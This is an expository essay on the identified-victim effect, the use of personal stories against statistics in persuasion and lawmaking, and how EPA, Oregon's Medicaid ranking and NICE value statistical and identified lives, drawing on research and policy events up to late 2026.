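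The meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues (2019), *Helping one or helping many?*, covers far more people, with 95 samples and 13,259 participants. On average, both intended and actual help were lower for larger groups of victims. People also expected helping a larger group to bring them less pleasure and have less impact. Empathy for the victims did not fall significantly, which casts some doubt on the idea that people simply feel less for a crowd. The result on pleasure agrees with Västfjäll and colleagues, who recorded activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling and found that it was highest when students looked at one child.

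This average depends on the quality of the studies behind it, and the results of several large or realistic tests conflict with it. Hart and colleagues and the preregistered replication of Kogut and Ritov found no such drop. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, concluded that compassion fade does not hold in real online donations. Meier also notes that experimenters have reversed the effect by showing people several appeals at once. Similarly, when Kogut and Ritov made people choose between one of the eight children and the other seven, 69% chose the seven.

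Donations after disasters don't fit the idea that concern generally collapses as the number of victims grows, though they are not a clean test either way. Zagefka (*Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations*, 2021) observes that very large disasters, such as the 2004 Asian tsunami, seem to attract more money than smaller ones. Private gifts after the tsunami exceeded $1 billion. But television also showed many individual survivors, so donors were responding to more than the death toll.

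### Whether people hold their feelings down

Slovic assumes that a crowd of victims arouses little feeling. Cameron and Payne proposed that it could arouse a great deal, but that people prevent this because they expect the feeling to cost them money or cause them distress. A built-in limit would be hard for fundraisers to change, but people who avoid compassion for these reasons might stop if they expected it to cost less or be less distressing.

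In a preliminary study by Cameron and Payne, 61 students rated helping eight children from Darfur as more costly than helping one (4.5 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale). The researchers then told some of 120 students to expect a question about donating. Only those students felt less compassion for eight children than for one. In a second experiment, the drop in compassion appeared only among people who were good at controlling their emotions. In a third, it appeared when people were told to damp down their emotions, but not when they were told to let themselves feel them. Moment-by-moment ratings suggested that people kept the emotion from arising, rather than feeling it, then pushing it away.

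The first of these experiments did not replicate in a larger study. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) reports a repeat with 1,177 Americans and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a question about donating. The paper also identifies a flaw in the original. The compassion scale given to everyone included a question about whether it was appropriate to give money to the children, so even students who had heard nothing about donating received a hint.

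Some of the critics worked at the same institutions as Slovic and Västfjäll, who favour the rival explanation. But the result does not support that explanation, because there was no drop in compassion for either side to explain. The repeat did not cover Cameron and Payne's other two experiments.

### Brain responses to 200 headlines

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, looked for the curves in brain activity. They scanned 25 people at the University of Sussex in 2019 while each read 200 short headlines adapted from real events. Each headline gave a country, a cause of danger and the number of people at risk, from one to tens of thousands. Half were about the United Kingdom and half about 56 other countries. After two seconds, the word "alive" or "dead" appeared. In another 100 trials, participants risked losing some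 of their entries in a draw for two £50 prizes.

Visual areas of the brain and part of the prefrontal cortex responded more strongly as the number of prize entries at risk grew. When British lives were at risk, no region responded more strongly as the number rose, and many responded less strongly. For lives abroad, several regions responded weakly to one person, more strongly to groups of two to 500, and weakly again to larger groups. Earlier theory had suggested this rise and fall, but Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler tested for it after seeing it in their plots, so it needs confirmation in new participants.

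The university's press release, Harris (2026), *University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises*, describes a broad decrease in response as the number of victims grows, wherever they live, but omits a result that points the other way. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler compared responses to deaths and survivals in three brain regions that earlier research links to feeling another person's pain. The difference between the two responses grew with the number of victims, both in Britain and abroad. Overall, these regions responded differently to deaths and survivals only when the victims were British.

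The same participants also completed a spending task, which shows why brain activity is a poor guide to action. They imagined being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood projects. On average, they allotted about £13,200 to save one British life, £14,900 to save five and £23,100 to save 32. Few reached the limit at those numbers. Spending rose with the number of British lives, while the brain response declined. But each additional life added less to the amount, and spending grew much more slowly than the square root of the number of lives. Participants allotted 1.75 times as much for 32 people as for one, whereas square-root growth would have made it 5.7 times as much.

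A weaker signal could reflect less sympathy, or greater difficulty in picturing 10,000 people than one. The headlines and the prize draw differed in who was affected, as well as in whether lives or money were at stake, because the endangered people were strangers and the entries belonged to the participant. Participants could not help anyone in the headlines, so the scans could not record a decision to help.

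### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, newspapers and broadcasters around the world showed the body of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned when his family tried to cross from Turkey to the Greek island of Kos. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (Ye et al., 2020) reports that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold in the days that followed. As with Jessica McClure, the money could not save the child who prompted it, but it went to many other refugees whom the donors could not name.

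The Swedish figure shows how much daily giving rose in the days after the photograph, but not when it returned to its old level. Even a brief surge could matter to the charity, since one week at 55 times the usual rate would bring in as much as 385 ordinary days. Public attention had certainly weakened by 26 May 2016, when 700 refugees drowned. Ye and colleagues note that this event received much less coverage and drew no comparable response from politicians. The two events differed in more than the number of victims, because the boy's death came with an exceptional photograph and the later drownings followed months of similar news.

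Some of the response lasted longer. *When neoliberals become activists* cites research linking tweets about the boy's death to expressions of solidarity on social media ten weeks later. In Canada, his death made refugees an issue in the 2015 federal election, and *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* connects it to a programme that resettled about 40,000 Syrians over the next two years. The election also brought in a new government, so the photograph's effect is hard to isolate. In a survey of Canadians who privately sponsored refugees, 83% said that his death had influenced them "very" or "somewhat". They were recalling their own motives, and the survey left out people who saw the photograph and did nothing. Still, sponsors commit to supporting a refugee family for months, which is longer than the photograph stayed on the front page.

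## Personal stories against statistics in persuasion and lawmaking

People moved by the photograph of Alan Kurdi could donate to help other refugees. Changing asylum law is a different kind of response, because a law covers everyone in the same position, including people the public finds less appealing. A story might therefore raise sympathy for one person without raising support for a policy. It could even lower support if the audience blames the person for his own troubles.

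### Whom viewers blamed for poverty

The American political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested this possibility in the 1980s. He distinguished episodic framing, which presents a public problem through one person's case or a single event, from thematic framing, which presents it through general conditions and figures. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), he recruited people in Suffolk County, New York, and questioned them before and after showing them videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. He treated responsibility for causing a problem separately from responsibility for relieving it, because a viewer may think a man lost his job through laziness and still want the government to retrain him.

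Viewers tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty when the news showed a particular poor person, but to hold society and government responsible when it described poverty as a general condition. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that television's reliance on individual cases hides the connection between social problems and what political leaders do or fail to do.

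The evidence for this well-known result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, note that Iyengar's poverty findings were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. They also cite an objection by Shah and colleagues that episodic stories differ from thematic ones in two ways at once, because they cover a specific event rather than a lasting problem and an individual rather than society. These differences can occur separately, since a report on one factory closure is specific but may concern a whole town.

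Springer and Harwood ran their own test with 197 American students. Some read an article that used statistics to argue for abolishing Social Security, the federal pension programme. Others read the same arguments from a retiree, either a 73-year-old chief executive or a 65-year-old whose memory problems had forced him out of work. A control group read about bees. On a five-point scale, support for Social Security averaged 3.74 in the control group and 3.81 among students who read the statistics, so the statistical article did not lower support on average. Support was 3.58 after the executive's story and 3.48 after the story of the man with memory problems. Compared with the statistics, the stories lowered support by about 0.4 and 0.6 of a standard deviation, respectively.

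Iyengar's explanation fits only some of these results. Students who read about the executive put more responsibility for retirement on individuals, and this accounted for about a quarter of his story's effect. A weaker belief in government responsibility accounted for about another fifth. Springer and Harwood did not detect either of these pathways for the man with memory problems, although his story lowered support at least as much. Students rated the men 2.55 out of 5 for likeability, so the stories did not work by making them likeable. Both men argued against the programme, and readers may have given the argument more weight because it came from a pensioner.

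### One polar bear or many

In 2011, Hart, who later led the unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the Rokia result, found that people supported climate policies more after reading about the danger to many polar bears than after reading about the danger to one. Polar bears are not to blame for melting ice, which suggests that stories can weaken support for a policy even when audiences do not blame the victim. People's willingness to change their own behaviour, for instance by installing efficient lighting, did not differ.

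Blame can't explain that result, but how well the remedy fits the problem might. People may think one bear in trouble needs a rescue, while a threat to the species needs something like a national policy. The same could apply to poverty, since giving money seems a natural way to help one family but not millions. However, the pattern did not appear when Hart and colleagues later measured support for government aid alongside donations, so a single study of bears is weak evidence for a general rule.

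Stories can also increase support for a policy when they are written to do so. Jones (2013) found that people who felt more warmly towards the hero of a story about climate change also perceived more risk and were more supportive of the solution presented in the story as the right one. Springer and Harwood describe an experiment by Niederdeppe and colleagues in which stories stressing the social causes of obesity made liberals more supportive of social remedies. The most effective message in that experiment combined a story with general information. A story's account of a problem's cause and remedy probably matters more than whether it has one central character.

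These effects don't necessarily predict votes. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner pooled 138 experiments on many kinds of political framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Its effects were small when people met competing frames, as they usually do in public debate.

### Vivid cases and estimates of how common a problem is

Stories may also affect policy by changing people's estimates of how common a problem is. Research on exemplification examines how readers generalise from the individual cases, or exemplars, in a news report. In 1994, Gibson and Zillmann gave people a magazine report on carjacking that included both figures and examples. Readers whose examples ended in death gave higher estimates of how often carjackings were fatal, even when the report contained accurate figures.

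In the same year, Brosius and Bathelt found a similar pattern with public opinion. The reports in their study stated what most people thought and quoted individuals on both sides. According to Springer and Harwood's summary, the audience seemed to count the people quoted on each side rather than rely on the stated majority. Quoting three critics and one supporter could make the public seem critical, whatever the poll figures showed.

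These experiments show that correct figures do not reliably cancel the impression left by a few cases, but they do not show that stories are more persuasive in general. Someone may come to believe that fatal carjackings are common and still oppose longer sentences. The difference between measuring beliefs about frequency and measuring support for a policy helps to explain why exemplification studies usually find vivid cases more influential, while the broader research on persuasion often finds statistics more influential.

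### Belief, attitude and intention

In a meta-analysis of 15 comparisons, Allen and Preiss (1997) found statistical evidence more persuasive than narrative evidence, with an average correlation of about .10. By the formula used earlier for donations, that is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, someone who reads the statistical message will be more persuaded than someone who reads the story about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the form made no difference.

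Their average mixed different kinds of persuasion. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) separated beliefs about the facts, attitudes towards a proposal or behaviour, and intentions to act. In the 15 studies they analysed, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more influence on intentions. A smoker might learn the size of the risk from a figure but decide to quit after hearing from a dying former smoker. People who run anti-smoking campaigns use personal testimony in the hope of this effect. The differences were small, however, and people who state an intention at the end of an experiment may not act on it.

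Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the subject was emotionally engaging: a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected the reader personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild or the decision concerned other people. Most votes on public policy concern other people, which favours statistics, but many of the best-known campaigns are about deadly diseases or violent crime. Stories should have the least advantage for a mild harm like the $20 billing charge.

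### What remains after a day

Most of the experiments in these meta-analyses measured persuasion soon after people read the message, but voters and legislators may hear evidence weeks before they use it. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) therefore measured beliefs twice, immediately and one day later. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. For one product they saw a statistic summarising several reviews, for another they read a single reviewer's experience, and for a third they got no information.

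After a day, the statistic had lost 73% of its effect on beliefs and the story only 32%, leaving 27% and 68% of their original effects. A statistic would therefore need about two and a half times the initial effect of a story (68 ÷ 27) to match it the next day. This faster fading matters less for a figure prepared for a vote that afternoon than for one the public is meant to remember until an election.

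Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap to how people retrieve memories. A story about a restaurant meal contains details that resemble the question "What did you learn about the restaurant?", whereas a count of positive reviews has little in common with it. Similar but irrelevant stories made the original harder to recall, so a campaign that publishes dozens of nearly identical cases may make each one less memorable. However, the experiments involved consumer products, and accepting a review doesn't require people to change their political views. The stories people remember may also be unrepresentative, since they would presumably remember a story about a freak case just as well.

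Recent work on donations also supports an explanation based on what comes to mind. In *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving*, Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026) asked people in Britain to divide £10 between the British Red Cross and the International Red Cross. Some expected a survey about victims of war afterwards, and others expected one about homelessness. Those expecting the war survey gave 12% more to the international charity, although they learned nothing about either organisation from the survey topic.

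The same researchers then worked with an international charity in Germany that was writing to 105,000 existing donors. A version of the letter that asked people to give as part of a neighbourhood group cut the probability of signing an additional pledge by 33%, which would have cost the charity about €30,000 a year if everyone had received it. Henkel and colleagues think the word "neighbourhood" made donors think of local needs. They did not test victims' stories, but if they are right, a story about a local child could draw attention to similar children nearby and away from children abroad.

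### Donation appeals written by language models

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short posts for cancer charities, some written by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. In the first experiment (658 participants), the average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post received 12.7%. In the second (642 participants), the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%.

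The differences range from 0.15 to 0.28 of a cent per post, which is small but would matter to a large charity if they held for larger gifts. The human writers in the first experiment were students trained in behavioural science. Those in the second were members of the public, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. Neither group was made up of professional fundraisers. Because the six charities shared a single bonus, the results are better evidence of which appeal won than of whether better writing raises total giving.

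Caffier and colleagues did not compare stories with statistics. The instructions allowed emotional language, but the 280-character limit left little room for a life story. Their findings on tailoring are more relevant to the choice of victim. In the second experiment, posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. Tailoring brought no such gain in the first experiment, and posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than correctly tailored ones. If the gain is real, a charity could cheaply show each donor the true case most likely to appeal to them.

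### Matching the form to the purpose

The results can be sorted by the campaigner's goal. The effect sizes below come from different kinds of study, so they are rough and should not be ranked against one another.

| Purpose | Form with better support | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Change a belief or attitude soon after the message | Statistics | About 0.2 standard deviations, in Allen and Preiss |
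| Encourage an intention to act | Story | Small, in Zebregs and colleagues |
| Still influence beliefs a day later | Story | 68% of the first effect left, against 27% for a statistic |
| Make a problem seem common | Several vivid cases | Varies by experiment |
| Raise donations | Neither, reliably | A correlation between .002 and .05 in favour of an identified victim |
| Change support for a government programme | Depends on the story's argument | 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, in Springer and Harwood |

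Policy campaigns can sensibly present one person's case and then the figures, since people may remember the story and the figures show that the problem needs a general remedy. The obesity experiment supports this combination. It may be a poor choice for fundraising, because adding statistics weakened the appeal for Rokia.

### The Ryan White CARE Act

Ryan White, an Indiana teenager with haemophilia, contracted HIV from a blood product. His school barred him in 1985, and the fight over his return made him one of the best-known people with AIDS in the United States. He died in April 1990, aged 18. That August, President George H. W. Bush signed the Ryan White Comprehensive AIDS Resources Emergency Act, which pays for the care of people with HIV who could not otherwise afford it.

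The law followed the death of a famous victim, but senators had introduced the bill in March, a month before he died. More than 100,000 Americans with AIDS had died by the end of 1990, hospitals in the worst-affected cities were struggling with the cost, and activists had been campaigning for years. Congress might well have passed a similar law that year without him, under another name.

White's name may still have helped. Most Americans with AIDS were gay men or people who injected drugs, and some politicians did not want to be seen helping either group. People with haemophilia made up only about 1% of cases, but a boy infected by his medicine let supporters present the bill as help for someone blameless. This may be why sponsors chose the name, though it cannot be confirmed from the voting record. The Senate passed the bill by 95 votes to 4, so White's name probably did not decide the vote,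 although it may have helped the bill reach the floor.

It did not secure full funding, as Congress authorised about $880 million for the first year but provided only about $220 million. Legislators can express support for a programme by authorising it, but to fund it they have to take money from something else.

### Crime laws named after victims

The evidence that a victim influenced a law is stronger when the law follows quickly. In July 1994, a neighbour with previous convictions for sexual offences murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. Within about three months, the state enacted Megan's Law, which requires the authorities to tell communities about certain sex offenders living nearby. That speed is hard to explain without her death and her parents' campaign. But Washington State had already adopted community notification in 1990, so Megan's case probably affected the timing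 of New Jersey's law more than its content.

California's "three strikes" law, which imposed sentences of 25 years to life on many repeat offenders, allows a rough comparison between two victims. Mike Reynolds began campaigning for it after a robber killed his 18-year-old daughter, Kimber, in 1992, but his bill failed in a legislative committee in 1993. That October, a man with a long criminal record abducted 12-year-old Polly Klaas from her home and killed her, and the legislature passed the measure the following March. The bill already had a named victim and a determined father when it failed, so those alone were not enough to pass it. Publicity around Polly's case probably made the difference, but 1994 was also an election year, and Washington's voters had just approved a similar law. Polly's father came to oppose the California law, which shows that a victim's family may not control how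 politicians use the case.

A list of successful named laws leaves out the bills that failed. The House passed Kate's Law, named after a woman shot in San Francisco in 2015, but the Senate never passed it. The murder of fourteen-year-old Emmett Till in 1955 became one of the most famous crimes in American history, yet Congress did not enact an anti-lynching law in his name until 2022. Legislators also choose which bills to name, and may attach a name to a popular bill that would have passed anyway or to a weak one in the hope of making opponents look callous. To measure the effect of a name, a researcher would need to compare named and unnamed bills with similar content and initial support, and even then could not easily separate it from the effect of the accompanying news coverage.

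Passing a law also does not guarantee that it will prevent harm. Zgoba and colleagues (2008) found no sign that Megan's Law had reduced sexual reoffending in New Jersey. Relatives and acquaintances commit most sexual abuse of children, and many have no previous conviction to disclose, but a stranger or neighbour with a record makes a frightening example. Exemplification research would predict this kind of mistake, in which a law fits the memorable case better than the typical one.

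### Which victims campaigners and journalists choose

Ryan White, Megan Kanka and Polly Klaas were all young, and none could be blamed for what happened. Campaigners would probably choose such victims if they understood the risk Iyengar described, that audiences shown an individual may hold that person responsible. Kulig and Cullen studied American laws named after crime victims between 1990 and 2016 and found that most of the victims were White, although Black Americans are far more likely to be murdered. Whether a harm leads to a named law may therefore depend partly on who suffers it.

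Journalists make similar choices when they illustrate a social problem. In 1996, the political scientist Gilens compared the poor people shown in American news magazines and on network television with the country's poor population. In the magazines, 62% of the poor people pictured were Black, compared with 29% of poor Americans. The public also overestimated the Black share of the poor, and the White Americans who overestimated it most were the most likely to oppose welfare. Gilens could not show that the pictures caused the opposition, since hostile readers may already have held those beliefs. But individual cases could reduce support for the people they represent in this way.

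A recent experiment suggests that a name by itself may not have this effect. In *How Framing of Income Eligibility Guidelines Affect Attitudes Towards Program* (Haeder, 2025), 4,157 people read descriptions of applicants for food aid or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The names suggested different racial and ethnic backgrounds, but this made no detectable difference to support. Support for Medicaid benefits fell when the description gave the applicant's income relative to the federal poverty level. Readers of a short written case may pay little attention to a name, or may avoid appearing prejudiced in a survey. In either case, bias could still enter earlier, when an editor or campaigner decides whose case the public will hear about.

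## What governments pay to save known patients and statistical lives

Laws such as Megan's Law followed the cases of particular victims, but governments usually decide how much to spend on safety before anyone knows whom the money will save. Regulators of air, roads and workplaces often compare the cost of a rule with the monetary value placed on preventing the deaths it should prevent. Health agencies compare the price of a treatment with the years of good health it should add. Neither calculation depends on whether the person saved is known, so extra spending on known patients has to come from an exception to these methods or from political pressure.

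### From a small risk to a value per death prevented

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. In general,

value of a statistical life = what each person would pay ÷ the cut in each person's risk,

which here is $100 ÷ 0.00001, or $10 million.

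The Salata Institute at Harvard explains that the $10 million figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. None of these people has agreed to die for that amount, and few could pay it to stay alive. The figure therefore doesn't cover known victims such as Schelling's girl.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it accept $10 million per expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use regression to compare workers with similar education, experience and injury risks. W. Kip Viscusi pioneered these studies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, the White House budget office has repeatedly endorsed the resulting values.

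Like the donation experiments, the wage studies suffer from publication bias. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) calculated that correcting for it would cut the average estimate by 70–80%. Viscusi later found much less bias in studies that used the US government's complete count of workplace deaths, so the size of the correction depends heavily on which studies are included in the average.

Surveys can include retired people and risks that workers don't face, such as cancer from polluted air. But respondents tend to name similar sums for different reductions in risk, a form of scope insensitivity. If people would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 but only $120 to remove one twice as large, the value of a statistical life is $10 million or $6 million, depending on which risk the researcher asks about.

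The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has traditionally based its value of a statistical life on 26 estimates, 21 from wages and five from surveys. The Independent's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* (2026) puts that value at about $11.7 million, citing the New York Times.

### Income, age and consent

Poor people can't pay as much as rich people to reduce the same risk, so valuing lives by what people would pay seems to make poor people's lives worth less. Agencies avoid this by using one national average. That works well when someone else pays for the protection, but poorer people who pay for it themselves, through higher rents or water bills, can end up buying more safety than they would choose because the average is set partly by richer people.

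Age raises a similar difficulty, because a rule that saves a 30-year-old usually saves more years of life than one that saves an 80-year-old. In 2002, an EPA analysis included an alternative estimate that valued people over 70 at 37% less than younger adults. Critics called it the "senior death discount", and the agency's head disowned it the next year. One argument for using a single value is that the amount people will pay for safety doesn't fall in proportion to the years they have left. But the argument for counting those years also has force, and health agencies that use QALYs do give more weight to longer remaining lives.

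The objection about consent is harder to answer. A roofer may not know his risk or may have no better offer, and someone living beside a factory was never paid to breathe its fumes. Economists reply that the figure measures how much people value safety and doesn't give anyone permission to endanger them. They add that regulators can't avoid putting a value on life, even if they never state one. An agency that rejects a $1 billion measure expected to save ten people has valued each life at less than $100 million. This is a good argument for stating a value, but it doesn't show that the value should come from the choices of workers with few options.

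### EPA's analysis of January 2026

In its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across). The rule covers new turbines, many of which burn gas to generate electricity. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision".

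The agency doubts several steps in the calculation. Researchers disagree about how steeply deaths rise with pollution at low concentrations, and whether pollution is harmless below some level. EPA had also often used a national average benefit per ton of pollution removed, although a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. It proposes to study whether to treat benefits separately in places that already meet national air standards, and to resume assigning dollar values to benefits once it is confident enough in its models.

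EPA still describes the health effects in words, including premature death, and estimates emissions in tons, but it doesn't estimate how many people the rule will save or kill. Doubts about the monetary value of a death can't justify that omission, though doubts about the effects of low concentrations might. Statistical victims can appear in such an analysis only as an expected number, so without that number the analysis omits them.

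The costs are uncertain too, but EPA reported them in dollars. It concedes that it probably overestimated the cost of pollution controls, and it assumed that companies would build between two and four of a new type of efficient turbine every five years. From this it calculated that the rule would save between $33.8 million and $87.0 million by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. EPA could have given a range for the health effects too. Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* quotes Joseph Goffman, a former head of EPA's air office, making this point, and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls the agency's arguments "unsupported".

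In this case the health effects may have been small. Nitrogen oxides help form both pollutants, and the rule tightens nitrogen oxide limits for some turbines while loosening them for others. EPA's yearly estimates add up to between a cut of 765 tons and an increase of 220 tons by 2032, so it isn't clear that the rule makes the air cleaner. EPA expected larger health benefits, of up to $670 million, from the stricter version it proposed in 2024, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

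An EPA spokeswoman told the press that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact", according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). Officials can weigh a harm without putting a dollar figure on it, but Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, argues in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without such a figure are easier to ignore.

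Viscusi went further in comments carried by Carrier Management (2026), calling a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" and warning that the policy would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental rules. Leaving the benefits blank in a sum that contains only costs has the same effect as entering zero, although EPA has not declared that a life is worth nothing. Viscusi has spent his career developing the method EPA set aside, but his criticism doesn't depend on his particular estimate, since almost any positive value would change the total.

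The uncertainty matters more for some rules than for others. In 2024, EPA tightened the national limit on fine particles and estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths. At $11.7 million per death, preventing that many would be worth about $53 billion. EPA put the total benefits at up to $77 for each dollar spent, so even if that figure were ten times too high, the benefits would still be several times the cost.

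### Later rules and court decisions

In February 2026, EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals from coal- and oil-fired power plants, again without putting a dollar value on health. A comparison in dollars might have helped the agency justify the repeal. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports 2024 estimates of $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, against $860 million in costs. Those estimates exclude the dollar value of the harm done by the metals themselves, but they show that monetizing doesn't always favour regulation.

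Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in March. According to National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026), the parties had filed no significant arguments on the merits by 23 June. The challengers can argue that an agency acts arbitrarily if it counts only the costs when it has established tools for estimating a benefit. That argument is harder to make because the duty to compare costs and benefits comes mainly from presidential orders. Lawyers point out in Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) that the Clean Air Act has its own tests, and that Congress largely chose not to make clean air depend on a price for human life.

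This feature of the Act helped preserve the 2024 limit on fine particles. EPA had asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit, partly because the agency had not considered costs when setting it. The court refused in June 2026, according to *U.S. court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations for coal-fired power plants* (Shepardson and Volcovici). *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* (Silva, 2026) reported in July that the agency has until early 2027 to put the limit into effect and identify the areas that exceed it. Neither decision settled whether EPA may leave health benefits out of its economic analyses.

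The agency has kept to its new practice. In December 2026, it rejected environmental groups' objections to the turbine rule's lack of health estimates, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026). The agency agreed to reconsider three narrower points, and opponents have 60 days to go to court.

### The rule of rescue and Oregon's list

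Patients differ from the people downwind of a power plant because a doctor can usually identify them before the government decides whether to pay. In his 1986 essay *Bentham in a Box*, the bioethicist Albert Jonsen used the term "rule of rescue" for the duty people feel to save someone who faces death. He observed that the impulse to throw a rope to a drowning person also leads people to provide transplants and artificial hearts. Jonsen saw this impulse as an obstacle to judging medical technology by its total benefit. He asked how far it should limit such calculations, but did not claim that it should always override them.

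Like Jessica McClure, dying patients are known individuals in urgent need, so a health service that spends more on them may be responding to the urgency rather than to their identity.

In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants for people on Medicaid and put money into basic care for a larger number. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died that December while his family was still raising the $100,000 for a bone marrow transplant. The case drew national attention, but early the next year legislators declined to restore the funding. In 1989, the state decided to cover more poor residents by ranking every treatment and paying for those above a line set by the budget.

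The first ranking, in 1990, divided the cost of each treatment by its expected benefit, meaning the improvement in quality of life multiplied by the years it would last. David Hadorn (1991) used two treatments to show the problem with this method. Capping a tooth cost $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, cost $4,015 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. Both came to just under $120 per year of full health, and tooth capping ranked one place higher. On these figures, capping 105 teeth would cost the same as one operation and bring about the same total benefit.

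The public and the commissioners found this unacceptable. The commission ranked treatments that prevent death and restore health near the top, gave cost a much smaller role and moved individual items by hand. Hadorn concluded that cost-effectiveness had conflicted with the rule of rescue. David Eddy, a physician who worked on medical decision-making, instead blamed poor data and overly broad categories of treatment. Both could be right, but better data would not have removed the conflict. When Ubel and colleagues (1996) asked people how many cures of a less serious condition would equal saving one life, their answers gave life-saving far more weight than their own ratings of the conditions implied.

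The commissioners were ranking treatments for people they would never meet, and they still put preventing death ahead of many small benefits, so that priority did not require a named patient.

### NICE's thresholds

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. It compares each medicine with existing care, divides the extra cost by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained, and normally recommends the medicine if the result is below a threshold.

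In 2006, 21 of the 27 members of NICE's Citizens Council, a panel drawn from the public, supported some form of the rule of rescue in exceptional cases. But NICE rejected an additional rule of rescue in its 2008 statement of principles, because paying for one patient can deprive others who are anonymous and have nobody to argue for them.

NICE makes exceptions that reach some of the same patients. It gives extra weight to QALYs for people with very severe conditions, and for ultra-rare diseases it applies a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times the standard one. It explains the higher threshold by saying that companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for very small groups. Ministers and journalists are also most likely to meet individual patients from these groups, but that doesn't show that familiarity produced the higher threshold.

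In 2026, NICE's standard threshold rose from £20,000–30,000 to £25,000–35,000 per QALY, the first change since NICE began work 26 years earlier. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. The government had agreed to the increase in December 2025 as part of a deal with the United States on medicines and tariffs. Ministers also took the power to set the threshold themselves. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), some of the 203 respondents to its consultation feared a net loss of health across the population if ministers used this power to raise the threshold.

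Comparing NICE with EPA shows that governments don't consistently pay more to save known people. If victims of air pollution lose an average of 20 years of life, EPA's $11.7 million per life comes to $585,000 per year of life, many times what NICE will normally pay for a patient already in a clinic. The difference comes mostly from what the two figures measure. EPA estimates how much money people would give up to be safer, while NICE works within a health budget that Parliament has already limited. Britain's Treasury values a QALY at about £70,000 when it uses EPA's approach.

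### The patients who lose when the NHS buys a costly drug

When the NHS spends more on one medicine from a fixed budget, it has less for everything else. Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated how much health other patients lose as a result by comparing death rates in parts of England that had received more or less money for the same kinds of disease. They concluded that the NHS produces one extra QALY for about £12,936. Later work has often used £15,000 per QALY.

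Suppose a drug costs £240,000 more than existing care and gives a patient two extra QALYs. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have given other patients 16 QALYs, so buying the drug causes a net loss of 14. With Claxton's original figure, the others lose about 18.6 QALYs and the net loss is over 16. In the first calculation, the loss to other patients might fall on 16 people who each lose a year of healthy life, or on 1,600 who each lose less than four days through longer waits and cancelled appointments. Although the patient knows what she has gained, probably none of the 1,600 will ever connect the delay with her drug.

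The table applies the £15,000 estimate to NICE's thresholds, old and new.

| Cost per QALY gained | QALYs lost elsewhere for each one gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| £30,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| £35,000 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| £100,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| £300,000 | 20.0 | 19.0 |

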